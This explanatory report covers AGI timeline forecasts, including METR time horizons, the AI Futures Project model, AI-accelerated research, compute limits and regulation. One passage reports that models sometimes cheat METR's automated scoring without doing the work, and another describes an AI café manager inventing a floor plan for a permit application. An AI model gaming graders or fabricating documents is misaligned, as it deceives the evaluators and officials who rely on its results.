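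### From a horizon to a date

Extrapolating takes one line of arithmetic:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3.1 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 9.33 doublings. The table shows when the trend would reach each length at three doubling times: a recent pace, the pace METR first published, and a much slower one.

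| Target at 80% success | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | April 2028 | September 2029 | February 2032 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2031 | September 2035 |

An error in the starting point has little effect on the dates. If the true horizon in May 2026 was half the estimate, every date moves later by one doubling, or 4 to 12 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it accumulates over all nine doublings. A work-year horizon arrives by the end of 2035 if doublings average no more than 12.3 months, nearly twice the average since 2019. METR made the same kind of extrapolation in 2025 and expected a work-month horizon at 50% success between late 2028 and early 2031.

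This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant while the inputs to AI progress, such as money, chips and researchers, all change. It also assumes that tests could measure a 2,000-hour horizon, although METR's original tasks stopped at about eight hours. The date it gives is for software tasks with clear right answers, not for AGI. Second Thoughts notes that many readers thought the 2025 paper confirmed that AGI would come within five years, although the paper says little about AGI and, if anything, is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Anyone using the table to date AGI also has to judge which horizon would be enough and whether law, management or medicine would follow programming.

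### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project makes these judgments explicit, at least for programming. Its first timelines model accompanied *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. One version assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it was at the start.

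*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, argues that a forecast based on the length of tasks AI can do should depend heavily on their current length, but that AI 2027's barely does. Even with an absurdly short starting length, the model's curve reaches infinity at about the same date. The curve also fits the historical data poorly, and titotal thought the arguments for its shape were weak. The AI 2027 team accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but kept the possibility of accelerating growth, because an AI that has learned to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes might go from month-long tasks to year-long ones more easily than from one-hour tasks to twelve-hour ones.

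That argument is plausible, but nobody can test it until AI is doing month-long tasks, and the date depends heavily on it. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, a constant doubling time of 4 months gives a work-year horizon in June 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the date is June 2028.

The group's later AI Futures Model uses effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in software. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts this into a level of effective compute. It then simulates how investment, research and AI's own contribution to research raise effective compute, to estimate when it will reach that level.

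In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his requirement for the Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. He was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the lower requirement explains only part of that change. It removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if each doubling takes 4 months, and by only about two if later doublings are faster. He also lowered the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because the trend was faster on METR's new task suite, though some of that difference may reflect the change of tasks. Over the roughly nine doublings between 3.1 hours and a work-year, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 14 months. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

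By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in horizons. Its members couldn't say which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version subtracts one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

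Uplift offers a less arbitrary target than horizons, since the model implies an uplift of about 32 in the median case. The current value is much harder to pin down. A METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believes is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 had a mean of 4. Starting from 1.04, with Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 instead. Staff surveys are also poor evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October some Anthropic employees were saying the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, and that METR considered such answers very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

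The second addition was revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The group extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on price changes and the share of chips that serve customers, so this is the least direct of the three.

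Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he supplied the main estimates for each, and the group admits that its members may have leaned unconsciously toward answers they already believed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, trusted the output less. With his estimates, the model gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident because the model leaves things out, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Both apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

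In November 2026 the group shortened its timelines again, after METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Kokotajlo now thinks that "the intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds better AI, "will be happening in 2027 after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that people who followed the companies' own statements should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

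### One scale for many benchmarks

The index in the revenue method comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. A single benchmark is useful only for a year or two, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. But benchmarks overlap, and the overlaps make it possible to chain them together. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that the score follows an S-shaped curve in

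α × (C − D)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The capability and difficulty values are those that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, is assigned a difficulty of zero. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index reports the same kind of result on a different scale, where the best models now gain about 15 points a year.

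No value of the capability index is defined as AGI, so estimating a date also requires converting the index into task length. Ho and colleagues found that capability (C) predicts METR's 50% horizon fairly well. Their formula, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), gives the horizon in minutes, which is about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Leading models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, which Ho and colleagues equate with a doubling of the horizon every five months, although the paper's footnote works out to about four. If the trend continues, capability reaches 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues translate this into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, nearly a work-year, so their weeks probably consist of 24-hour days. The result is fairly close to the 4-month column of the table above, after allowing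 for the easier standard of 50% success.

The same data show progress speeding up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The easy stretch that Fithian found in METR's tasks can't explain the acceleration, because the index doesn't use METR's human times. The evidence for it is still weak, since the method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. A forecast made in September 2024 from the older trend would have been slightly too low for the following year.

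Whether AI progress is speeding up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has nothing like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. The Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line while METR's horizons have risen exponentially, although both describe the same models. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting a specific event, such as the first AI to finish a particular kind of project, but then needs some evidence about where on the scale that event lies.

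### Can the newest horizons be trusted?

The estimates have become much less precise as horizons have grown. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives three reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026): the suite has few very long tasks, METR often has to guess how long they would take a person, and the best models now solve nearly everything in it. By April, Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete.

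Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also questions the times that METR did measure, because they come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people, many of them METR's own professional contacts. If these people were unusually slow or fast, all the horizons would be wrong by a similar factor, which would change the current level but not the doubling time. Statistical choices also affect the level. In March 2026, METR changed its analysis, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At 4 months per doubling, a 20% cut delays an extrapolated date by five or six weeks.

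Cheating can have a larger effect. METR scores the tasks automatically, and models sometimes fool the scoring program without doing the work. Suppose a model attempts ten 8-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. If β is 1 and METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is 5.3 hours. If METR leaves out the attempts with cheating, the horizon is 10.7 hours. If it counts them as successes, on the grounds that the model might have managed an honest solution, the horizon is 18.7 hours. The highest and lowest figures are 1.8 doublings apart, or about seven months at the recent pace. In June 2026 METR had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that its figures for the model were not robust.

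In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani raised a different doubt in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025, and on that curve growth starts to slow on 6 June 2025. They also multiplied two S-curves together, one for basic language ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that AI companies began to train into models in 2024. In that version, improvement in reasoning starts to slow in June 2026, and the forecast diverges from METR's exponential in July.

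Their single curve fits the existing data more closely than METR's line does, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They minimized the error in hours, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence, while METR minimized the error in logarithms. The single curve has done badly since. It is an S-curve with its midpoint in mid-2025, so the horizon at that time should be half of the eventual maximum. The longest horizon then was between the one hour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the five hours that Claude Opus 4.5 reached that November, which puts the maximum between 2 and 10 hours. Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours within days of the preprint, although the lower end of its interval leaves some doubt about whether it exceeded that maximum.

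The two-part model is harder to refute, because it allows another surge whenever researchers make a breakthrough. On 20 November 2026, METR published the first results from after the model's July split, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is evidence against a plateau in 2026, at least for work that a program can check.

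The update was less favorable to AI on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics and code because a computer can grade the answers, and nobody has an equally easy way to grade the choice of a research direction. The tests of AGI used by LEAP and the AI Impacts survey include much work that is hard to grade, so the time horizon for programming may reach a work-year well before AI meets either test.

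Internal figures from AI companies give some idea of the gap between test tasks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If β is 1 and each task takes the midpoint of its range, both sets of figures imply a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and roughly 3 hours in October. A month before the March figures, METR had measured Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The horizon was therefore much shorter on real research than on METR's test tasks, but it still doubled about every four months, much like METR's.

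Naam reads the company data more pessimistically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. A constant factor of 33 would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at 4 months per doubling. If the factor keeps growing, as Naam believes, the delay will grow too, and the table's dates will be a poor guide to real work. The two readings may differ because an agent can improve a lot at tasks it usually fails while remaining too unreliable to reach 80%. A few months of data from two companies are not enough to determine which measure will matter more for AGI.

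The trend-based forecasts also provide little independent confirmation of each other. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to translate their index into task lengths, and the AI Futures Project relied on them for the first version of its model. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, all three forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

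## Why do informed people disagree about the years to 2035?

The well-known optimists about AGI mostly name years between 2027 and 2030. Several well-known skeptics now say AGI is about ten years away. Taken as a median, that is 2035 or 2036, which means a chance of nearly 50% by the end of 2035. The two sides therefore disagree much more about 2029 than about 2035. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how AI learns, how research speeds up, how many chips the world can make, what jobs consist of and whether governments will step in.

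### Who expects what, and by which definition

Demis Hassabis has shortened his AGI forecast quickly. He said five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026 and two to three years in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. At Davos in January 2026, when he still thought AGI was five to ten years away, he said it must have physical skill and every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. If he still uses that definition, the middle of his range has moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029 in nine months. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so the change may not be entirely a response to evidence.

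Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower bar for his main forecast. In December 2025 he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. To qualify, it must pass a broad set of tests, and then teams of people with full access to the system must fail to find a weak point after months of trying. Legg was still "comfortable" with 50% in mid-September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November he raised it to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. That left 13 months if "by 2028" means before 2028 begins, or 25 if it includes that year.

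Legg expects full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. That would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, so the two founders disagree by several years even though both are quoted as saying 2028.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has not changed his forecast date. In January 2025 he predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal notes. A year later he told an audience at Davos that AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five, Fortune (2026) reported. The 2025 prediction and the one about Nobel-level research both end around January 2028.

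Paul Christiano went further in November 2026, giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows development down. The blogger Zvi reports this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, predicts AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

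On the other side, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* in June 2026 that AGI will not arrive this decade. He accepts Hassabis's January definition, so the two disagree about progress, not about what AGI means. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. He and Marcus used to think that a machine able to replace a human worker was decades away, but 80,000 Hours pointed out in January 2026 that they now say about ten years. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is in the same range.

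People often list the programmer Andrej Karpathy with the skeptics, because in October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was writing about coding tools and didn't give a new date for AGI, but Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, treats this as a complete reversal.

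Ege Erdil, who debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected them to disagree more.

### Learning, memory and reliability

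A language model's network doesn't change while people use it. A new employee gets much better over the first few months by learning what works, whereas a model plateaus almost at once. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. In January 2026 Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and in April he named continual learning as an unsolved problem, along with memory, basic reasoning errors and inconsistency. Tom's Guide attributes his shorter forecast partly to progress with AI agents, and doesn't mention a solution to any of these problems.

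Events in late 2025 are good evidence that current methods can get further without continual learning or a new architecture. Many commentators had said that agents would be useless until somebody achieved one or the other. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and programmers began handing it whole projects. Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. He thinks that more computing power and more training made each step reliable enough. Small improvements per step make a large difference over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

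Unreliability may not explain all the failures, however. According to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin reports, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so even unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognize the successful one would raise success from 50% to only about 67%.

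Skeptics also doubted that language models could produce anything original. In July 2026 Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, given how well the subject suits its training. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had prepared with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished independent checks on 27 November and that the main ones succeeded, but that the Clay Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognized a solution.

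This makes it very hard to argue that current methods can only repackage what people already know. But in January Hassabis set a harder test, which was to come up with the breakthrough conjecture in the first place. A good proof also doesn't show that a model can learn a job by doing it. Even some people who expect AGI early consider the lack of this ability a serious gap. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn limits their usefulness, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030.

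A model that kept getting better at one company's work for six months, without retraining by its developer, would considerably raise the probability of AGI by 2035. If models still level off within weeks in 2029, that probability should fall even if their test scores have kept rising. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. A pass would be strong evidence of originality, but a failure would be only weak evidence against it, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

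### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of AGI before 2030 depend heavily on the idea that AI will help build better AI, which will help even more. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and saw data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

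Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as before. The nine years left until the end of 2035 would contain about 12 years of progress at the old pace if the speed-up were 1.3, and 27 if it were 3.

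The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders who look only at publicly released models can still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but says that publishing the evidence could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

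Wiblin had a less dramatic explanation in July. Anthropic's Mythos model made six months of progress in three, but its successor two months later was back on the old trend. Mythos was probably far bigger than earlier models, which might account for the jump. METR's later findings count against this explanation for the period as a whole. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

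Whether a speed-up compounds depends partly on economics. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so a project needs 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Anthropic says that each employee now ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In a discussion of that figure on the forum LessWrong, Thomas Kwa of METR and a commenter work out that if half the work couldn't speed up at all, researchers could only have used about twice as much code. So either researchers have found ways to substitute code for other work, or much of the extra code has little value.

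Computing power is another bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists often write output as a product of powers, such as

research = labor^0.4 × compute^0.6

With this formula, a hundred times as much labor on the same chips gives 6.3 times as much research (100^0.4). If the exponent on labor is 0.2, the same increase gives only 2.5 times as much. Nobody knows the right exponent. Wiblin infers from the Mythos documentation that Anthropic considers compute much more important than staff, and he thinks replacing the whole staff with AI could double the pace of research or multiply it by 20.

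AI research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose each generation of AI takes twice as much research as the last, and the first takes 12 months. If each generation also makes research three times as fast, the next ones take 8 months, 5.3 and 3.6, with the time per generation shrinking toward zero within three years. If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the next ones take 16 months and 21. The first case is an intelligence explosion. In the second, progress slows down even as AI does more of the work. One researcher told Wiblin that some work that took him a year during his doctorate would now take an afternoon, yet AI research as a whole has advanced at a roughly constant rate. The *AI 2027* team left rising difficulty out of its first model, and adding it moved the team's dates one to two years later.

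Judgment may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic found that when its researchers had chosen a direction they later considered wrong, Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20% of the time (AI did the judging). METR, however, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

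Naam's comparison of internal company data with benchmark trends, described above, is a reason to doubt that research has sped up as much as the index. The multiplier for the next two years should help settle this. If outside evaluators measure four or five times the old pace in 2028, without faster growth in compute, AGI by 2035 becomes much more likely. If the multiplier stays near 2, the gains aren't compounding, and a date like Erdil's looks more reasonable, although progress at twice the old pace would still bring AGI sooner than the old trend.

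### Chips, power and money after 2030

Effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade, according to an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind that the Russian technology site ixbt summarizes in *Что будет после AGI* (2026). Each year, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, training algorithms became three to six times as efficient, and rising investment accounted for the rest of the growth.

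80,000 Hours argues that the AI industry can't keep growing this fast. It has grown by taking chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses, and by 2032 it would be using a huge share of all of them. After that, AI could grow only as fast as the world builds new chip factories and improves the chips. Training a single model might by then cost $1 trillion, which investors are unlikely to pay unless AI has already shown that it can replace labor on a massive scale. On this view, 2028 to 2032 is a "make-or-break" period, and if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of it, the chance of it arriving in any later year is smaller.

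By Wiblin's figures, AI could use up the spare chipmaking capacity in 2030. The compute available for AI triples every year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20%. If better value per dollar supplies a factor of 1.5, the AI industry needs twice as many chips each year, so its share of chip production has to grow by a factor of 2/1.2, or 1.67. Starting from an assumed 15% in 2026, that share would reach 25% in 2027, 42% in 2028 and 69% in 2029, and would have to reach an impossible 116% in 2030. From then on, compute could grow by a factor of only about 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 a year.

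How much this matters for 2035 depends on algorithmic progress. This illustration assumes that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and that each further tenfold increase has an illustrative 8% chance of being the one that achieves it. At the present pace of one tenfold increase a year, each year to 2030 has an 8% chance, which adds up to 32%. If compute triples each year and effective compute grows tenfold, algorithms must contribute a factor of 3.3. Algorithmic progress might continue at that rate after 2030, or it might slow along with compute growth, because researchers would have less new compute for experiments. The last row of the table assumes half as many doublings from algorithms.

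| After 2030 | Growth in effective compute per year | Chance of AGI per year, 2031–2035 | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10 times | 8% | 72% |
| Compute slows | 6 times | 6% | 63% |
| Compute and algorithms slow | 3.3 times | 4% | 53% |

The yearly chance peaks before 2030 in this example, but the five slow years still contribute 21 to 31 percentage points, so "make-or-break" is too strong. The yearly chance would drop more steeply for someone who thinks AGI needs only slightly more compute than companies have today, because that person would expect AGI most likely by 2030 if it comes by 2035 at all.

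Ord also worries that companies are getting less for their compute. A model learning to predict text gets some feedback from every word, but one learning by attempting hard problems may write hundreds of pages and then get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that the second kind of training could be a millionth as efficient as the first. Epoch AI replied that he had little data, that it came from early models, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 every year.

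80,000 Hours also believed in January that more than two thirds of the gains from "reasoning" models came from giving them longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Wiblin partly withdrew this claim in July. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person, even as the tasks became longer. Companies could therefore let AI think for roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as an employee. This would be a one-time increase, and it might not improve the results much.

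Funding could limit AI growth before chip supply does. Big technology companies were on course to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Wiblin estimates that they need roughly as much in annual revenue to earn it back. In July he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach an annual revenue rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. If investors refuse to finance a much larger round of data centers in 2028 or 2029, compute growth will slow early and the probability of AGI by 2035 should fall. The probability should rise if chipmakers expand production by, say, 50% a year instead of 20%, or if algorithms keep improving at the same rate after compute growth has slowed.

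### From tests to whole jobs

Most jobs include some work that a computer can't easily grade, such as deciding what to pay attention to, and the results of that work may take months to appear. The evidence is less favorable to AI when the tests are more like a real job.

On GDPval, an OpenAI test with tasks from 44 occupations, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders for these newer results were AI systems, which may favor AI answers more than people would. But GDPval's tasks are well defined, and someone else has already chosen them. AA-Briefcase, a newer test, simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganized files and conflicting demands. Claude Fable 5 fully completed only about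 3% of its tasks.

Running a business is harder still. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an AI gets $500 and a vending machine. A year ago, models finished with about $1,000. They now make around $10,000, though the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Andon Labs has also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop lost about $30,000 in three, mostly to rent. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone don't prove much, but Wiblin's impression is that the AI managers gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

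He also objects to METR's time horizons because the people METR timed were new to the software they worked on. An employee who knows it well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. A ten-hour horizon would then equal one hour of that employee's work, and if the horizon doubles every four months, AI would need another 13 months to reach ten hours of it.

The main disagreement is over whether training AI on tasks with clear answers also makes it better at other tasks. In 2025 it seemed not to help much, since reasoning models became far better at mathematics but not at booking a flight or organizing an event. Agents have since improved at such tasks, probably because companies trained them on those tasks directly. If AI needs special training for each kind of work, it will take much longer to cover every occupation than if it can apply what it has learned to new kinds of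 work. AI companies may know how well training transfers, but Wiblin has found nothing published about it.

Even a system that could do whole jobs might not be practical to use. In March 2024 Legg said that AGI might exist soon but that deploying it widely was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature (ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder*). These obstacles don't affect a test of capability alone, but they could delay AGI as LEAP defines it, which has to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

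If an AI-run shop makes a steady profit against human competitors before 2030, without people stepping in, the probability of AGI by 2035 should go up a lot. It should go down if models excel at every standard test by 2028 and still lose money running a café. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 can be checked sooner. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can't do these things by the end of 2027, it will have fallen short of the expectations of a forecaster whose median date for full automation is as late as 2040.

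### Pauses and regulation

Christiano's one-in-three chance applies only if nobody slows development down. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Earlier that year, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

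So far there is little sign that Amodei's appeal has had an effect. METR was still working at Anthropic when he made it, and found the company moving about twice as fast as before. By early December Amodei had published a second essay proposing legislation, and OpenAI had suggested that companies publish a measure of how well their models predict text, so that outsiders can follow progress. Zvi's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI had also released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks is too short to judge a policy, but the proposed measures mostly make AI progress easier to observe and don't limit it.

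Stronger proposals include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Christiano wants companies to stop improving frontier algorithms until security and safety research catch up. He worries that if a company builds a very powerful system and delays its release, someone could steal it in the meantime. Hassabis warns of a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards rise, but he thinks that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

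The length of a pause matters much more for 2035 than whether one happens. In the example with an 8% chance for each tenfold increase, a one-year pause in algorithmic progress alone lowers the probability of AGI by 2035 by about 4 percentage points. If chips also stop improving and growing in number that year, the probability falls by 8 points. A three-month pause would barely change the probability. A five-year pause on algorithms would lower it by about 20 points, or less if researchers quickly caught up afterwards.

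A binding agreement between the United States and China that lets inspectors check large training runs would lower the probability of AGI by 2035 more than any voluntary pledge. A serious AI accident before 2030 would probably lower it too, by making such an agreement easier to reach. If legislation fails and the companies go back to racing each other, the probability should go up, because forecasts that assume no slowdown will need a smaller correction.

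## How accurate were forecasts of human-level AI made before 2020?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 yet, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. The famous early predictions were far too optimistic. Predictions made after about 1973 have a more mixed record, and many of them can't be scored because the forecasters never said exactly what would count as success.

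### Simon, Minsky and Good

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the best-known early predictions against their original wording. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 40 years after his prediction. Simon also said, without giving a date, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

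In 1960 Simon gave a date for something close to human-level AI, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually leave out the next passage, where Simon expects humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But humans can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines are able to do. Read literally, the quotation is a forecast of what machines would be capable of by 1980, and the machines of that year were nowhere near it.

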